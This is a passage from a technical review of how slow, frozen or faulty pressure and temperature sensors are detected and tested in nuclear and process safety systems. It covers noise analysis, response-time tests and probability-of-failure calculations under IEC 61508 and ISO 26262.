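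Noise moves the sensor only slightly around its operating point, so the test result applies to a large transient only if the sensor responds in proportion to both small and large changes. Analysts look for departures from proportionality by plotting how often each size of fluctuation occurs. A healthy transmitter normally gives a symmetrical bell curve, and a lopsided curve can mean that the transmitter responds differently to rising and falling pressure. AMS developed measures of this asymmetry to detect oil loss. In one plant, a level transmitter stood out from the other three in its group, and the manufacturer confirmed that it had lost oil.

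### How accurate the noise method is

Hashemian reports laboratory tests in which engineers measured the response times of the same transmitters using both pressure ramps and noise analysis. The two results differed by less than 0.05 seconds in 79% of cases and by 0.05 to 0.10 seconds in another 16%. The nuclear industry concluded that noise analysis is accurate to better than 0.10 seconds, which is true of 95% of these results.

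An error of 0.1 seconds is trivial for a sensor whose response time has slowed to 4.2 seconds but large for one that should respond in 0.2 seconds. *Sensor response time monitoring using noise analysis*, written before anyone had adequately validated the method, made a similar distinction, concluding that noise could potentially reveal gross changes but could not yet measure response time reliably. The later tests justify more confidence, but they come from a company that sells the method, and a laboratory can supply cleaner noise than a plant does.

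Results from plants suggest that serious slowing is uncommon. AMS followed 16 transmitters for five years, and one slowed by about 30% after 36 months because its sensing line was blocked. If the transmitter's response time had started at 0.2 seconds, it would have risen by 0.06 seconds, barely more than the 0.05 seconds by which repeated noise tests vary. Hashemian adds that blocked lines cause slow response more often than the transmitters themselves do. The count of 31 detectable failure modes out of 35 covers only transmitters, so it leaves out this more common cause.

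Some measurements, such as the pressure in a containment building and the level in a storage tank, fluctuate too little for noise analysis, so testers have to inject a signal of their own.

### Checking for frozen values

A frozen-value check that looks for exact repetition can miss a sensor that has stopped responding if its electronics still work, because electronic noise keeps its readings changing. In *Fault detection in a physically redundant MEMS accelerometer array*, Watson and Reichard tested three small vibration sensors made like computer chips, isolating one on foam while a calibrator shook its neighbour. The shaken sensor read 0.97 g, and the isolated one still produced 0.025 g of its own electronic noise.

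The check can also reject a healthy channel. If the plant computer stores a new value only when the reading has changed by a set amount, a healthy channel in a quiet period looks frozen in the archive, even though its live signal is changing.

Checking the size of the fluctuations avoids both problems, provided the engineer uses the live signal. If the process noise is equally strong at all frequencies, the variance of a first-order sensor's output is inversely proportional to its time constant. If the time constant becomes 21 times as long, the standard deviation of the noise therefore falls by a factor of about 4.6. If the 0.1% noise in the earlier examples all comes from the process, the slow sensor's noise is 0.022%. One minute of data is enough to estimate the healthy sensor's noise to within about 4%, so an alarm set to trigger below 0.05% would catch both slow and frozen sensors and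 rarely flag a healthy one.

That alarm level is valid for only one operating condition. When operators stop a pump, turbulence may fall, making every healthy channel quieter. An engineer can record the normal noise for each condition or compare the channels with each other at the same moment. Comparison still works when conditions change, but it fails if all the channels have frozen, as the vanes did on the A330. A channel may also be quiet because the plant has fitted a snubber or electronic filter to reduce noise. Power Magazine warns that both lengthen the response time, so the low noise would correctly indicate a slow channel even though nothing has broken.

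Another check measures whether two channels fluctuate together. Watson and Reichard calculated the correlation between signals at each possible time shift and proposed a majority vote to decide which sensors are working. Random noise suits this check because the correlation has one sharp peak, at the shift that aligns the signals. A steady vibration at one frequency produces a peak at every full cycle, so a peak doesn't identify the right shift. Turbulent pressure noise should therefore work better than the regular pulse of a pump.

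For two first-order sensors driven by the same random noise, the correlation with no time shift is 2√(τ1τ2)/(τ1 + τ2). The table gives the results for the running example, leaving out electronic noise.

| Measure | Healthy channel | Slow channel | Frozen channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break frequency | 0.80 Hz | 0.038 Hz | none |
| Noise, standard deviation | 0.10% | 0.022% | 0 |
| Correlation with a healthy channel | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0 |

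Two slow channels would have a correlation of 1 with each other, so a majority vote on correlation would reject the healthy channel, just as a median comparator does. The break frequency would still identify the two slow channels.

### Using a model as another channel

Analytical redundancy replaces the missing independent sensor with a model that estimates the quantity from other measurements. The altitude calculated from airspeed and angle of climb was one example. Watson and Reichard point out that someone has to know the system well enough to build the model. Comparing identical sensors doesn't require this knowledge.

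Calculating a tank's level from its inflow and outflow can reveal faults that all its level sensors share. Suppose the tank has a cross-section of 20 square metres and takes in 1 cubic metre a minute more than it lets out, so the level rises by 5 centimetres a minute. If three level transmitters all stay still for ten minutes, when the level should have risen by 50 centimetres, they have probably all frozen, or a flow measurement is badly wrong. The calculation becomes unreliable over longer periods because flow errors accumulate. If the inflow is 10 cubic metres a minute and its meter is 1% off, the calculated level drifts by 30 centimetres an hour. The check should therefore use short periods and restart from the measured level each time.

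Finding a slow sensor also requires an estimate that responds faster than the sensor does. In a vessel where water and steam are in equilibrium, temperature determines pressure. Near 285 °C, the pressure rises by about 1 bar for each degree. A thermometer could therefore show during a cooldown that three pressure transmitters had frozen beforehand. But if the thermometer takes 4 seconds to respond, it lags about as much as the slow transmitter, and the residual between the measured and estimated pressures stays small throughout a fast transient.

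Ray and Phoha (2002), in *Fault Detection and Identification via Multi-Level Hypotheses Testing*, accumulate evidence from residuals, which can come from a model or from other sensors. They used four thermometers on the main steam pipe of a 320-megawatt coal plant, where the steam is about 560 °C. Their program converts the four readings into residuals that don't depend on the true temperature. After each sample, it updates the probability that each sensor is reading normally, too high or too low. They set the program to allow about one false alarm per sensor per year.

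To test the program, they added 2.5 °C to one sensor's readings from normal operation for 100 samples, or 25 minutes. The probability of failure it calculated rose sharply for that sensor and stayed very low for the other three. This is good evidence that the program can detect a constant error, but little evidence that it can detect a slow sensor, because the plant stored a reading only every 15 seconds. In that time, a sensor with a 4.2-second time constant registers 97% of a sudden change.

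The same approach could help find slow channels if sampling were faster and "slow" were one of the hypotheses. Steady samples would barely change the probability that a sensor is slow, so evidence from one brief transient would carry over to the next, even a month later. A persistence timer cannot carry evidence over in this way.

### What regulators accept

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* describes a first attempt to relax the calibration schedule. The NRC approved on-line monitoring in 2000 with fourteen conditions, but the industry found a few of them so restrictive and expensive that the approval was not worth using. AMS submitted a new method in 2020, and the NRC accepted it to the extent described in a safety evaluation dated 11 August 2021.

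The approval covers pressure, level and flow transmitters, and each plant must still apply to change its own licence. In the draft evaluation, the NRC asked applicants to explain how they would use backstop calibrations and to justify any alarm limits that differ from AMS's. If the recorded signal passes through other instruments, the plant must attribute any error to the transmitter until tests show otherwise.

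The operator of Vogtle Units 1 and 2 in Georgia was the first to propose calibrating sensors according to their condition instead of on a fixed schedule. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2022) lists a September meeting on the proposal, and AMS reports that NRC approved it. AMS says it has obtained approval for six reactor units and submitted requests for 11 more. Plants were still applying individually in 2026. NRC's *Callaway, Unit 1, Application To Revise Technical Specifications* (2026) records an application of 7 April to add a monitoring programme at that plant.

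One of NRC's conditions concerns slow sensors. Many American plants no longer have to test response time periodically, and they often justified dropping the test by citing their regular calibrations. A technician who applies a test pressure during calibration may notice a sluggish reading, but a plant that replaces most calibrations with drift monitoring loses most of these chances. NRC therefore requires such a plant to reassess whether its justification still holds, and suggests that it may need to rely on noise analysis instead.

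## Testing channels by injecting a change

When normal operation doesn't produce the change needed for a check, someone has to create it. A plant can run for months without a fast transient, and noise analysis covers only small movements around the operating point.

Hashemian (2011), in *Measurement of Dynamic Temperatures and Pressures in Nuclear Power Plants*, recalls that the nuclear industry of the 1960s and 1970s typically accepted manufacturers' response times as fact instead of testing them. Cain and Foster (1977), in *A Practical Means for Pressure Transducer Response Verification*, report that concern about sensors deteriorating had led the NRC to extend time-response checks to the entire protection channel, including the sensor.

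### A pressure ramp beside a fast reference

Technicians test pressure transmitters with a ramp, a change in pressure at a constant rate, because reactor safety analyses assume that an accident can produce one. They isolate the transmitter from the process and connect it to a hydraulic generator, which applies the ramp to both the transmitter and a much faster reference sensor. Once both readings are changing at the same rate, the delay between them is the transmitter's response time. This equals the time constant τ for a sensor with one first-order lag, and the sum of the time constants for a sensor with several. Because the reference sensor is independent of the plant's channels, the test detects a slow transmitter even if the whole group is equally slow.

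The ramp has to last long enough for the readings to become parallel. Suppose the slow transmitter from the earlier examples (τ = 4.2 seconds) receives a ramp of 5% of span per second. A technician who measures the delay at 5% of span above the starting pressure will get only 2.3 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds at 30% above it.

The direction of the ramp matters too. Hashemian compared a healthy transmitter with one that had lost the oil from one of the two chambers beside its diaphragm. The table gives their response times in seconds, measured at three levels on the ramp.

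| Level | Healthy, rising | Healthy, falling | Oil lost, rising | Oil lost, falling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 171 |
| Medium | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 19 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1.1 |

The damaged transmitter would have passed a rising-ramp test with a limit of, for example, 0.5 seconds. The low-flow trip at Millstone needed transmitters that could follow a fall, so a rising ramp alone would have been the wrong test.

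Some transmitters also respond differently to slow and fast changes. The patent *Response time verification of in situ hydraulic pressure sensors* describes a test that applies one slow and one fast ramp and uses the results to set an upper bound on the response time for every transient the sensor has to follow. *Measurement of the Dynamic Response of Differential Pressure Transmitters* describes an automatic tester that applies a step by using a valve to switch the transmitter between two pressures, while a fast reference records the actual change. The tester also applies broadband noise, uses the result to predict the transmitter's step response, and compares this prediction with the measured response.

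All these tests apply the pressure at the transmitter, so they can miss a fault in the sensing line. In Hashemian's laboratory, a Barton transmitter responded in 0.12 seconds by itself and in 0.27 seconds with 30 metres of sensing line. With a fitting that simulated a line blocked across 75% of its diameter, it took 3.00 seconds. A ramp applied at the transmitter would have given 0.12 seconds in all three cases.

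According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), sensing-line tests are unimportant when a new plant starts up, because builders normally clean the lines or purge them with nitrogen. That is reasonable for a new line. Older plants also purge their lines, but Hashemian warns that purging may not remove a blockage.

### Heating a thermometer in place

Reactors measure coolant temperature with resistance thermometers, which contain a platinum wire whose resistance rises with temperature. The traditional way to test their response time is to plunge one into water at a different temperature, flowing at 1 metre a second, and time how long the reading takes to cover 63% of the difference.

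In a plant, the thermometer often sits in a thermowell, a closed metal sleeve that projects into the pipe. Any air gap between the thermometer and the sleeve slows the flow of heat. When Hashemian withdrew one thermometer by a millimetre, its response time rose from 3.3 to 7.5 seconds. The NRC's *Resistance Temperature Detector Time Response Characteristics* (1980) warned that the plunge test could be wrong by up to a factor of 3 for thermometers installed in nuclear plants.

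The loop current step response (LCSR) test heats the thermometer from inside while it is still in the pipe. A technician near the control room disconnects the thermometer from the plant's instruments and connects it to a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit that converts small changes in resistance into a voltage. Raising the current from 1 or 2 milliamps to between 30 and 60 warms the platinum wire by about 5 to 10 °C, and the technician records the warming. The coolant's temperature fluctuates, so technicians repeat the test and average the records. Hashemian shows averages of 20 and 40 records.

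The heat starts in the wire, so the warming curve differs from the response to a change in coolant temperature. But heat going out crosses the same layers as heat coming in. Both curves are therefore sums of exponentials with the same time constants τ1, τ2 and so on, in different proportions. Fitting the warming curve gives the time constants, and these are enough to calculate the response to a step in coolant temperature. With two of them, the share of the step that the reading has still to cover after time t is

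(τ1e^(−t/τ1) − τ2e^(−t/τ2)) / (τ1 − τ2)

If τ2 is much the smaller, the second exponential soon dies away. Setting the rest equal to e^(−1), or 37%, gives the response time

τ = τ1(1 − ln(1 − τ2/τ1))

If the fitted time constants are 3 and 0.5 seconds, the response time is about 3.5 seconds. A correction factor accounts for even faster exponentials, which are too fast to resolve in the data.

The calculation is valid only if the heat leaves sideways through those layers. If much of it escapes along the thermometer or soaks into material at the centre, the heat takes a different path out than it takes in. Hashemian checked the method in more than 100 laboratory tests on thermometers of one make. The plunge tests averaged 3.67 seconds and the LCSR tests 3.86 seconds. Across four makes, almost all the LCSR results were within 10% of the plunge results, which matches the accuracy NRC gave in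 1980.

LCSR can also find installation errors before a plant restarts. In one set of 24 thermometers, a test during cold shutdown found one that stopped about 1.2 centimetres short of the bottom of its thermowell because somebody had used the wrong pipe fitting. In other plants, cleaning the thermowell cut the test result from 11.6 to 4.7 seconds in one case and from 22.5 to 7.5 seconds in another. These results are not the response times at power, which depend on coolant temperature and flow.

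The LCSR test does not cover the plant's electronics, because the technician has disconnected them. It warms the wire by only a few degrees, so it does not check the top of the range. In reactors that pipe coolant to their thermometers through a bypass, it also does not measure the time the coolant takes to arrive.

Technicians can also test some pressure transmitters electrically. In a force-balance transmitter, a small motor opposes the pressure and holds the sensing rod still. When a technician switches the power off and on, the output shows how quickly the rod rebalances. *Investigation of Response Time Testing Requirements* calls this a viable response-time test for transmitters of that type.

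### How large the change has to be

After a step of size A, the healthy and slow sensors in the running example differ by

gap(t) = A(e^(−t/4.2) − e^(−t/0.2))

The gap peaks at about 0.82A after 0.64 seconds. A step of about 2.5% of span therefore takes the gap past the 2% threshold for only 0.4 seconds, which a plant computer that stores one reading a second could miss. If the comparator has a persistence time of 5 seconds, the gap must stay above 2% for that long, which requires a step of 6.7%.

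Milder faults also take larger steps to detect. For a sensor that has slowed from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the gap peaks at only 0.33A, so the step has to be at least 6.1% for the gap to reach the threshold even briefly.

An engineer who records the test can use a smaller change than the comparator needs. Subtracting the steady difference between the channels leaves mainly noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.14% in the earlier example. When τ is 4.2 seconds, a 1% step would produce a gap almost six times that standard deviation.

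A small step cannot show that a channel has lost the top of its range. To check that the channel can follow the pressure from 60% of span to the 80% trip setting, the test must raise the input by 20% of span, which would trip the plant if it were done on every channel at once.

### Choosing an input that separates the models

Active fault diagnosis generalizes this calculation. It uses a mathematical model of the healthy system and one for each fault to look for a test input that makes the models' outputs distinguishable while disturbing the system as little as possible. Passive diagnosis uses only the inputs that occur in normal operation.

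Khandelwal, Weiland and Khalate (2017), in *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems*, describe an influential version that Campbell and Nikoukhah published in 2004. It deals with one healthy and one faulty linear system, and assumes that the uncertainties have known bounds. Let Y0(u) be the set of all output records that the healthy system could produce after the test input u, and Y1(u) the corresponding set for the faulty system. The problem is to

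minimise ‖u‖ subject to Y0(u) ∩ Y1(u) = ∅

where ‖u‖ measures the overall size of the input. With no record in common, the two systems cannot be confused as long as the bounds are correct.

In the pressure example, suppose that any reading may be off by up to 0.5% of span at any moment. Healthy sensors have time constants from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and faulty ones have time constants of 1 second or more. The hardest pair to tell apart is a healthy sensor at 0.3 seconds and a faulty one at 1 second. After a step of size A, their error-free readings differ by at most 0.42A. That difference must exceed 1% of span to keep the two error bands from overlapping, so the smallest sufficient step is about 2.4% of span.

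The shape of the input matters as well as its size. If the pressure took 5 seconds to rise by the same 2.4%, the error-free readings would differ by only about 0.3%, and the records could overlap.

A 2014 set-based method by Scott and colleagues represents the uncertainty with zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with flat sides. A zonotope is an interval for a single reading, such as the error band of ±0.5%, and has many dimensions for a record of many readings. If the system is linear and the errors add to its output, the test input moves each shape without changing its form, so it must move the shapes far enough apart that they no longer touch. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, the method finds the smallest separating input without computing all the others, and takes less computation than an earlier method by Nikoukhah.

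Khandelwal and colleagues fix the energy of the input and search for the input that maximizes the difference between the two models that are hardest to tell apart. If even the best input leaves that difference at zero, no input of this kind can identify every fault. Their method suits piezoelectric devices that alternate between acting as actuator and sensor, because it uses only the response after the input stops.

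If the noise is Gaussian, it has no firm bounds and either model could produce any reading. The sets of possible readings then always overlap, so a test can only make a wrong diagnosis unlikely. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, propose a measure of how well an input separates the models in this case. For each wrong model, they square the difference between its predicted reading and the true model's, divide by the variance of the wrong model's prediction error, and average the result over N consecutive samples. The diagnosability is the smallest of these averages across all wrong models and all stretches of N samples.

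At constant pressure, the diagnosability between a healthy sensor and a slow one is zero, no matter how long the record is. Over a stretch of the record that contains a pressure step, the diagnosability is positive, and doubling the size of the step quadruples it.

The true model is unknown during the test, so the method chooses each input to maximise the geometric mean of the separations between all pairs of models. Suppose one input would separate two pairs by 9 and 0, and another would separate both pairs by 2. The first input has the higher ordinary mean but leaves one pair indistinguishable. The method would choose the second input because its geometric mean is 2, while the first input's is 0.

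After each reading, the program updates the probability of every model by Bayes' rule. It also rejects models whose prediction errors do not fit the expected noise. When a fault's probability passes 95%, the program reports that fault. Otherwise, it reports that it could not identify one.

Kong and colleagues tested the program in 500 simulated runs for each setting. In a system of two water tanks, the faults were a leak from either tank and a leak from one to the other. The active method's failure rate fell to nearly zero as N increased, while the passive method's fell more slowly. The difference was much larger for a satellite orbiting Mars that had lost some of its turning force about one axis. With the satellite's normal control inputs, the passive method failed in more than 45% of runs even when N was large, while the active method soon did far better. Random errors of 10% in the fault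 models had little effect.

The true fault was missing from the program's list of models in a fifth of the tank runs. When the researchers removed the step that rejects poorly fitting models, along with a related safeguard, the failure rate settled at 20%. Without them, the program assigned every unlisted fault to a listed one.

The simulations are better evidence for the method than its mathematical guarantee is, at least for pressure channels. The proof that the program eventually identifies the true fault assumes that diagnosability grows without limit as N increases. Transmitter readings cannot meet this condition because they cannot differ by more than their range. The framework also uses the same measurement equation for every fault, so to test for a slow sensor, a designer would have to include the sensor's lag in the model of the plant.

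### Trips and faults that tests cause

During a ramp or LCSR test, the channel is out of service. A plant with 2oo3 voting can bypass it, which leaves 2oo2, or put it in the tripped state, which leaves 1oo2. By Kenexis' figures, bypassing the channel raises the system's chance of failing on demand about 15-fold during the test. Tripping the channel lowers that chance but makes false trips about 1,000 times as frequent. If a plant kept one channel tripped for an hour each month, those 12 hours would on average cause more false trips than the rest of the year.

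Hashemian adds that ramp tests expose staff to radiation, lengthen outages and can damage transmitters, valves and sensing lines.

Testing can also introduce the kind of fault it is meant to find. If a technician forgets to reopen the isolation valve, the pressure trapped behind it gives a steady, plausible reading, like a frozen sensor's. Connecting test equipment can let gas into a sensing line, as may have happened at WNP-2.

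Some transmitters have an adjustable damping control, which smooths the signal by slowing its response. *Investigation of Response Time Testing Requirements* warns that technicians can set it wrongly during calibration. Ramp, step and noise tests can detect the resulting slowdown, but drift monitoring cannot. In one boiling-water reactor, Hashemian found response times of 0.17 seconds in two of four flow transmitters and 0.52 and 0.53 seconds in the other two, which were slower because of inadvertent damping. A plant that calibrates transmitters and measures their response times should calibrate first, since an earlier measurement would miss a damping error made during calibration.

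### One channel at a time or all together

Technicians ramp-test one transmitter at a time. They can run LCSR on up to four thermometers at once, the usual number in one instrument cabinet. Changing the process itself, for example by moving a valve to raise the pressure slightly, tests every channel together.

| Test | Includes sensing line or thermowell | Includes plant electronics | Can check top of range | Finds channels that are all equally slow |
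| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp at the transmitter | no | as far as the recording point | yes | yes |
| LCSR | yes | no | no | yes |
| Small process change | yes | yes | no | only with a fast reference |

A process change keeps all the channels in service and does not require anyone to open a valve on a sensing line. But the pressure has to stay well below the trip setting, and in a real process it rarely changes in a sudden step, so it has to rise by more than the 2.5% that a step would require.

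Testing one channel at a time leaves the others to protect the plant and lets the technician take the bypassed channel to its trip setting. But one person using a faulty procedure can make the same mistake on every channel. Spreading the tests over several weeks and assigning different technicians would make this less likely, and would give staff a chance to find the first mistake before anyone repeated it.

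The best interval between tests depends on how often faults arise and how long each test takes. Let f be the number of disabling faults a year in one channel, T the interval in years, and d the time out of service for each test. Let p be the chance that a test leaves the channel disabled until the next one. If each test finds every existing fault, the channel is out of action for an average share of the time of about

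fT/2 + d/T + p

Suppose f is 0.02 and each test takes 2 hours. The sum of the first two terms is smallest, at 0.3%, when T is about 55 days. Monthly tests give 0.36%, and yearly tests give 1%. If one test in 100 leaves the channel disabled, p adds another 1% whatever the interval. In that case, having a second person check the valves after each test would help more than any change in the schedule.

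Hashemian's records suggest most sensors slow down gradually. About 1,000 tests of pressure transmitters over 12 years showed only small increases in response time, and he concludes that one test per fuel cycle, every 18 to 24 months, is enough. Thermometers may need more attention, since four of 20 in one plant exceeded their limit and needed replacing between 2008 and 2010.

Blockages can develop much faster. One transmitter in Hashemian's records became noticeably sluggish between October and November 2010, and its signal returned to normal after staff flushed the sensing line. A plant that tested only once per cycle could have run with that fault for more than a year, and the test would still have missed it if the ramp was applied at the transmitter.

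## Calculating the risk from faults the tests miss

If the yearly test cannot reveal a fault, every later test of the same kind will miss it too. The fault stays in the channel until someone replaces the transmitter, uses a different test or needs the channel in an emergency. A fault that the test can reveal lasts a year at most, so the faults it misses can cause most of the risk even if they are a minority.

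### Failure rates and coverage

Safety engineers calculate this risk with formulas based on IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry. The calculation starts with the rate of dangerous failures. Diagnostic coverage is the share of these failures that automatic self-tests detect. The rate of the remaining failures is called the dangerous undetected failure rate, λ. If a channel has 5 dangerous failures per million hours and self-tests detect 80% of them, λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 114 years.

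Proof-test coverage, C, is the share of these undetected failures that a periodic test reveals.

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the system cannot act when the plant needs it. Its average over time equals the fraction of time the system is out of action. For systems that have to act less than once a year, the standards define four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Average PFD |
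| --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

These ranges apply to the whole safety function. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand add the PFDs of the sensors, logic and valves. A function with sensors in the SIL 3 range may therefore still fail to meet SIL 3 because of its valves.

### One channel with an imperfect test

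With a constant failure rate λ, the chance that a fault has appeared by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. Let T be the interval between tests and L the channel's service life.

Faults that the test can reveal arrive at the rate Cλ. The chance that one is present climbs from zero just after a test to CλT just before the next, so it averages CλT/2. Faults that the test misses arrive at the rate (1 − C)λ, and no test removes them. The chance that one is present climbs from zero to (1 − C)λL over the whole service life and averages half of that. Adding the two gives

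PFD ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

Rausand and Lundteigen give the same formula in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, with the interval between full overhauls in place of L. According to Control Global's *SIS*, the time counted for faults the tests miss returns to zero only when someone replaces the device or rebuilds it to as-good-as-new condition.

Suppose λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the plant tests the transmitter yearly (every 8,760 hours), and it stays in service for 15 years (131,400 hours). The test is static, so it misses the 30% of faults that are visible only in transients.

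| Faults | Calculation | Average PFD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revealed by the test | 0.7 × 0.00876 / 2 | 0.0031 |
| Missed by the test | 0.3 × 0.1314 / 2 | 0.0197 |
| All | | 0.0228 |

With the static test, the channel is out of action without anyone knowing for about 2.3% of the time on average, and the 30% of faults that the test misses cause about 87% of this undetected downtime. A perfect yearly test would reduce the average to 0.44%. Over 15 years, the expected undetected downtime is four months with the static test and 24 days with the perfect one.

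Running the static test monthly would lower the PFD only to 0.0200. Keeping the static test yearly and adding a test every five years that reveals the missed faults would lower the PFD to 0.0096, because those faults could then last five years at most.

The average also does not show how much the risk grows. Just before the test at the end of year 15, the chance that the channel has failed is 0.046, twice the average.

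### Three channels with a shared cause

In this notation, the earlier formula for a 2oo3 system with independent channels and perfect tests is (λT)². To include common-cause failures, engineers often use the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share β of each channel's failures disables every channel at once. The other failures remain independent. Lundteigen and Rausand treat the shared failures as one extra component that the whole group depends on, which gives

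PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

With β at 5%, independent failures contribute 0.00007 and shared failures contribute 0.00022. The total is about 0.0003, which is in the SIL 3 range.

Rausand and Lundteigen adapt a method from IEC 61508 to imperfect tests. If repair time is negligible, their formula for 2oo3 reduces to

PFD ≈ 4(1 − β)²P² + βP

where P is the average PFD of one channel. When the tests are perfect, P is λT/2 and the two formulas agree. With the static test, P is 0.0228, so the independent failures contribute 0.0019 and the shared ones 0.0011. The total is about 3 × 10⁻³, ten times the figure for perfect tests and in the SIL 2 range.

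The decline is gradual. The static test makes no difference in the first year because neither kind of test has taken place yet. The missed faults then accumulate, and the yearly average passes 10⁻³ in the fourth year.

A β of 5% may also be too low for the missed faults, because one bad seal design or one repeated calibration mistake can slow several channels. If half of the missed faults disabled all three channels together, the PFD would be about 0.011, which is in the SIL 1 range.

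### How these faults escape the count

The formulas for perfect testing assume that test conditions match those in a real demand. Rausand and Lundteigen call this assumption unrealistic, though sometimes adequate. It is badly wrong for a slow transmitter, because the test is static and a real demand is a transient.

A designer can make the same mistake with diagnostic coverage. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook used in the Norwegian petroleum industry, count a comparison between redundant channels as a self-test. This is reasonable for a dead channel, but a designer who applies one coverage figure to every fault will also count slow channels as detected.

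Lundteigen and Rausand treat the time needed to detect a failure covered by diagnostics as negligible, so the channel is out of action only during the repair. If the 30% of faults visible only in transients were counted this way, with repairs taking 8 hours, they would appear to contribute 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ × 8, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. In the worked case they contribute 0.0197, about 8,000 times as much. Comparing channels in steady state should therefore count as no diagnostic coverage for these faults, however often the comparison runs.

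Other faults never enter λ. IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate the contribution of random hardware failures, which come from natural wear. It relies mainly on procedures to deal with systematic failures, which come from errors in design, installation or operation. Hauge and colleagues cite a transmitter with a plugged sensing line as a "non-physical" failure, because the transmitter still works. An engineer who counts only worn or broken hardware would leave this failure out. The Norwegian method includes systematic failures, which Hauge and colleagues say can be the dominant contribution.

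Failure records also miss some faults. They contain only the failures that somebody noticed, and a technician who finds a transmitter that is sluggish but gives a correct static reading may record a minor defect rather than a failure. A failure rate based on those records will then be too low for the faults that are hardest to see.

A test can also miss part of the channel. For example, a pressure test at the transmitter does not check the sensing line. Hauge and colleagues account for such gaps by adding a fixed probability of "test independent failures" to the PFD, or by lowering the coverage.

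A fixed probability suits faults present from the start. If one channel in 100 has had too much damping since installation and the test cannot reveal it, the PFD is 0.01 higher from the first day. The term (1 − C)λL/2 suits faults that develop in service, such as a line that gradually blocks.

The worked case counts every missed fault as a complete failure, which is too pessimistic for some demands. During a slow rise in pressure, a transmitter with a 4-second lag still trips the plant nearly on time. If all the missed faults were lags like this one and the lag mattered in only half of the demands, their contribution would fall to about 0.0099, which is still three times that of the faults the test reveals.

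Conversely, multiplying an average PFD by the yearly number of demands would understate the risk when one event both creates the demand and activates the fault, as a fall in pressure could in the boiling-water reactors.

### The latent-fault metric for cars

ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, sets a separate target for hidden faults. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* gives the standard's narrower meaning of a latent fault: one that causes harm only together with another fault, and that neither a safety mechanism detects nor the driver perceives within a set time. The latent-fault metric is

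1 − (rate of latent faults) / (rate of all faults that are not dangerous by themselves)

The single-point fault metric is the share of the total fault rate that comes from faults that are not dangerous by themselves. A fault that causes harm only in combination with a second fault therefore improves the system's score. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* calls this unusual and suggests it is probably why the standard also has a latent-fault metric.

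The targets depend on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. *SG- Safety Goal*, a blog post about the standard, lists the single-point targets. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016) gives the limits on the overall rate of dangerous events from random hardware failures.

| Level | Single-point metric, at least | Latent-fault metric, at least | Dangerous events per billion hours, below |
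| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASIL B | 90% | 60% | 100 |
| ASIL C | 97% | 80% | 100 |
| ASIL D | 99% | 90% | 10 |

At ASIL B, the limit on dangerous events is a recommendation.

The overall failure rate is not enough, as an example of an electric steering system from *In Compliance Magazine* shows. The steering motor's drive circuit fails 28 times per billion hours. A check on the motor current detects 90% of these failures and opens a relay to cut the power. The other 10%, or 2.8 failures per billion hours, can cause unwanted steering by themselves.

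The check is useless if the relay has stuck closed, and nobody would notice while driving because the relay is supposed to stay closed. If it sticks 100 times per billion hours and nobody tests it during the car's 9,500 hours of use, it will be stuck for about 0.05% of that time on average. A stuck relay and a detected motor-circuit failure would then coincide about 0.012 times per billion hours, which is negligible beside 2.8. Never testing the relay would therefore have little effect on whether the total stays within a limit, but it would show up in the latent-fault metric.

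The designers in this example test the relay by switching it at every start-up, which works because it makes the relay move. The analysis is based on an assumed rate of about one start-up an hour.

The latent-fault metric is accurate only if the coverage figures used to calculate it are accurate. Suppose a car has three redundant sensors, none of their faults is dangerous alone, and 30% of the faults appear only in transients. If the monitoring detects all the faults that appear in steady state but none of the others, the metric is 70%, which is enough for ASIL B but not for C or D. An analyst who assumed that comparing the sensors detects 99% of all faults would calculate 99% and pass the same design for ASIL D.

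According to *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors*, ISO 26262 covers defects in the sensor itself, while ISO PAS 21448 covers limitations caused by the environment. A sensor that works as designed but gives a poor reading in heavy rain could therefore meet every hardware target in ISO 26262.

### When ordinary transients count as tests

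Cars brake and turn on every trip, and some plants change load every day. These harmless transients can reveal slow channels without a special test if they are large and fast enough and someone examines the records.

Suppose such transients occur at random, once every M hours on average, and reviewing the records after each one reveals a faulty channel with probability d. A new fault then lasts M/d hours on average, and the missed faults contribute about (1 − C)λM/d, as long as M/d is much shorter than the service life.

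With one transient every three months and a perfect review of each record, the missed faults' contribution falls from 0.0197 to 0.0007. The channel's total PFD is then 0.0037, lower than the 0.0044 for a perfect yearly test. If staff examine only one record in five, the total is 0.0064. If they examine none, it returns to 0.0228, however many transients the plant goes through.

This calculation assumes that the review finds every fault, but a comparison between channels misses faults that all the channels share. In a 2oo3 system with β at 5%, those shared faults contribute 0.05 × 0.0197, or about 0.0010, to the group's PFD. Even with a perfect comparison after every transient, the PFD is then about 0.0012, just outside the SIL 3 range. Noise analysis or a comparison with a fast reference sensor could reduce the contribution from shared faults.

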